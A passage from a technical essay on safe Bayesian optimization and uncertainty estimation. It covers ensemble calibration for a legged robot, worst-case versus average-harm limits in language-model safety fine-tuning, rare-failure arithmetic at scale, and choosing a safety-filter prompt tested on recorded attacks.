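A Bayesian last layer is a simpler version of the same idea. The network supplies a list of features φ(x), and the model is uncertain only about how to weight them:

f(x) = wᵀ φ(x).

A weighted sum of fixed features, with a normal distribution for the weights w, is a Gaussian process with a linear kernel, like the one Sui and colleagues used for film ratings. Abbasi-Yadkori's multiplier is valid for this model if f is such a sum and the length of w is at most B.

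The model's uncertainty estimate assumes that the network's features are right. Suppose the network gives familiar inputs and untested, unfamiliar inputs the same single feature, with a value of 1. If the prior variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.01, then after 100 trials on familiar inputs, the model's standard deviation is about 0.01 for both groups.

Ensembles are the most common substitute. Engineers train several networks from different random starting points and use the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025) describes the reason this should work as an informal intuition that networks with different starting points tend to reach different solutions, so they disagree more about unseen inputs. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that ensembles have done well outside their training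 data in some examples, but their intervals rarely contain the truth as reliably as those of Gaussian processes.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested an ensemble of five networks that predicts the movements of a four-legged robot. Errors tended to be larger where the networks' predictions were more spread out, with a rank correlation of 0.90 after 100 predicted steps. But only 4.6% of the true values lay within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a calibrated normal model. If the errors were normally distributed, the ensemble's standard deviation would be about 17 times too small.

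The software caused part of this error. At each step it started all five networks from their average prediction, so the differences between their predictions could not build up. Letting each network continue from its own prediction raised coverage to 33%. Rescaling the spread with other recorded data corrected the one-standard-deviation interval but not the wider two-standard-deviation interval, which matters more for safety. Singh studied only one robot and one way of walking, so other ensembles may do better or worse.

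SafeOpt uses uncertainty both to choose the next trial and to certify that an input is safe. An ensemble like this suits only the first purpose, where it is enough to rank the safe inputs correctly by uncertainty. Certifying an input requires the actual size of the possible error. An ensemble could therefore guide a search like LoSBO, in which separate limits on slope and noise ensure safety.

SafeOpt's safety proof would still hold with a neural network's confidence intervals if they all contained f in every round with probability 1 − δ, but this has not been proved. The convergence proof fails because it relies on the exact formula for how much a Gaussian process learns from each trial. Online conformal correction can control a model's long-run error rate, but it adjusts after errors happen.

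Ensembles can still be useful in practice. Vignola and colleagues used one to train a remote-controlled race car that made 60 control decisions per second from 45 measured values. After initial training on recorded drives, the car improved while keeping collisions within the limit in three runs. A version that used only the ensemble's average had higher collision costs, which supports taking disagreement among its members into account, even without a proof.

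### Limits on average harm

Most safety training for language models limits average harm and checks the limit at the end. Chen and colleagues' comparison method, which uses a penalty, reacts to violations, so the model may break the limit repeatedly while the penalty adjusts. Vignola and colleagues say more generally that many constrained reinforcement learning algorithms ensure safety only once they have converged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical test of the finished model, which gives better evidence about the model people will use but does not restrict the versions produced during training.

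Every version of a model can meet a limit on average harm and still produce some very harmful outputs. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves that an acceptable average does not rule out serious failures. Suppose the average damage from fine-tuning must not exceed 0.1, and damage above 1 on any example is unacceptable. If 9% of the examples get worse by 1.1 and the rest stay the same, the average is 0.099, so the model meets the limit.

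When damage cannot be negative, the average gives some protection. In this example, at most 10% of cases can have damage above 1. But fine-tuning can also improve some answers, which offsets the damage elsewhere. If half of the examples got worse by 2 and the other half improved by 2, the average would be zero.

Entesari and Fazlyab therefore limit the share of safety examples on which the model gets much worse. In their main experiments, the probability of the desired safe answer is allowed to fall by more than about 10% of its value on at most 5% of the examples. The algorithm follows the usual fine-tuning direction unless that would break the limit, and then it makes the smallest correction that keeps the update within the limit.

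This method defines a safe set directly in the space of weights. It needs no kernel because it calculates how each small step affects known examples. The starting model is automatically a safe seed, however badly it behaves, because the algorithm measures damage relative to that model. The guarantee requires exact calculations over all the safety examples, but in practice the algorithm uses small random batches, and the researchers acknowledge that the resulting noise can lead to violations.

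| Method | What has a limit | When the limit applies |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty-based training | Average harm | At the end, if training converges |
| Training with a final safety test | Average harm | For the model that passes the test |
| Chen and colleagues | Average harm | For every version tried |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | Share of examples that become much worse | Throughout training, if calculations are exact |
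| Wachi and colleagues | Average cost of a run | For every pair of targets tried |

### One in a million, a billion times

Averages and rates become especially misleading when a model acts very often. If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm, a billion actions produce

10⁻⁶ × 10⁹ = 1,000

serious failures on average. This figure does not require the failures to be independent. If they are, the chance of no failure at all is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is zero for every practical purpose. To keep the chance of even one failure below 5%, it would be enough to limit the risk of each action to 5 in 100 billion.

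SafeOpt's failure probability δ, by contrast, covers the whole run. Under the Bayesian formula with 101 inputs and δ = 0.05, the multiplier rises only from 4.0 in the first round to 10.0 in the billionth, so a guarantee for a very long run need not be impractical if the model's assumptions are true.

However, δ covers only what the user counts as a trial. Suppose x is a setting of a language model and the constraint limits its harm rate to one in a million. Even if SafeOpt correctly certified a setting, a billion uses of it could cause 1,000 serious failures without violating the constraint. To cover every action, the user would have to treat each one as a separate input, which again raises the problem of comparing whole situations.

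Rare harm is also difficult to measure. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million independent tests, even if no failures occur. A search over 20 settings would need 60 million tests if results from one setting gave no information about the others. A Gaussian process could reduce that number, but only by assuming that nearby settings have similar rates of rare failures.

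### Testing where failures do no harm

A drone can break if it crashes during a test, but testing a safety filter on recorded attacks harms nobody, even if the filter misses some. When tests are harmless, developers can try as many bad candidates as they like and need a guarantee only for the one they choose. They can therefore use constrained optimization, which is probably an important reason why SafeOpt is rare in work on language models.

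Jawad and colleagues use this approach to choose a prompt for a language model that blocks malicious requests. Their simpler method first generates a fixed set of prompts, then tests each one on separate labelled requests and calculates an upper limit on the share of attacks missed. Among the prompts whose limit is low enough, it selects the one that lets through the most harmless requests. The method tests each prompt individually, so it needs no distance, kernel or safe seed.

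Suppose there are ten candidate prompts, the permitted share of missed attacks is 5%, and the chance of wrongly approving any prompt must stay below 10%. A prompt that misses no attacks in testing must then be tested on at least 90 to be approved. With a permitted share of one in a million, it would need about 4.6 million. The result also holds only for future attacks that resemble the test data, and attackers have a reason to try something new.

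Recorded data is not always enough, because an agent's action may change what people do next, and their reactions will not be in the recording. Chen and colleagues also point out that people may inspect or even deploy versions of a model before training ends. Safe exploration is relevant when useful information comes only from real use and some trials could do real damage.

### Tuning a few settings around a fixed model

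PLS shows what a realistic use might look like. The large network learns from recorded data, where its mistakes are harmless, and the safe search adjusts only two numbers in live operation. Low targets provide a plausible seed, and a two-dimensional grid is small enough to compute. Stenger and colleagues similarly explain that ordinary Bayesian optimization has an advantage over deep reinforcement learning because it tunes controllers whose structure engineers already understand, and so needs few trials.

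A company could apply the same idea to a language-model agent that handles refunds. The search might vary the largest refund the agent can approve alone and the score at which it must ask a person, while keeping losses from wrong refunds below a set threshold. Both settings have a clear scale, and the search could start from a low refund limit with frequent human checks. Engineers could discuss how quickly losses might rise with the limit. If only one setting mattered and losses always rose with it, increasing it in small steps would be simpler. Safe Bayesian optimization would be more useful if the effect of each setting depended on the others.

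This example works because the harm is frequent, measurable and limited. The same search would be a poor way to decide how much access an agent should have to a power station, where a disaster could follow weeks without an incident.

Earlier tasks can help supply the initial safe settings. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) tunes antennas and gets these settings from experience with other antenna problems. This saves work, but the settings are only predicted to be safe for the new antenna, whereas SafeOpt's proof requires them to be known to be safe.

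The prior can also be learned from simulations and related tasks, as Krause proposes in *Safe and Efficient Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a talk that connects safe Bayesian optimization with deep reinforcement learning. The algorithm then only has to learn how reality differs from the simulation, which may be a much simpler function. A simpler function allows a smaller norm bound, which greatly reduces the number of functions that SBSRL, the method used for the race car, has to sample.

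Vignola and colleagues allow the prior to come from a simulator or recorded data, as long as the user has a meaningful bound on the remaining error. For a robot, engineers can estimate that error from measured masses, delays and friction. For a language-model agent, they would have to know how far real users and attackers can differ from simulated ones. Even a good match between the simulation and records from settings already in use would not show that the simulation is accurate for the untried settings the search is meant to explore.
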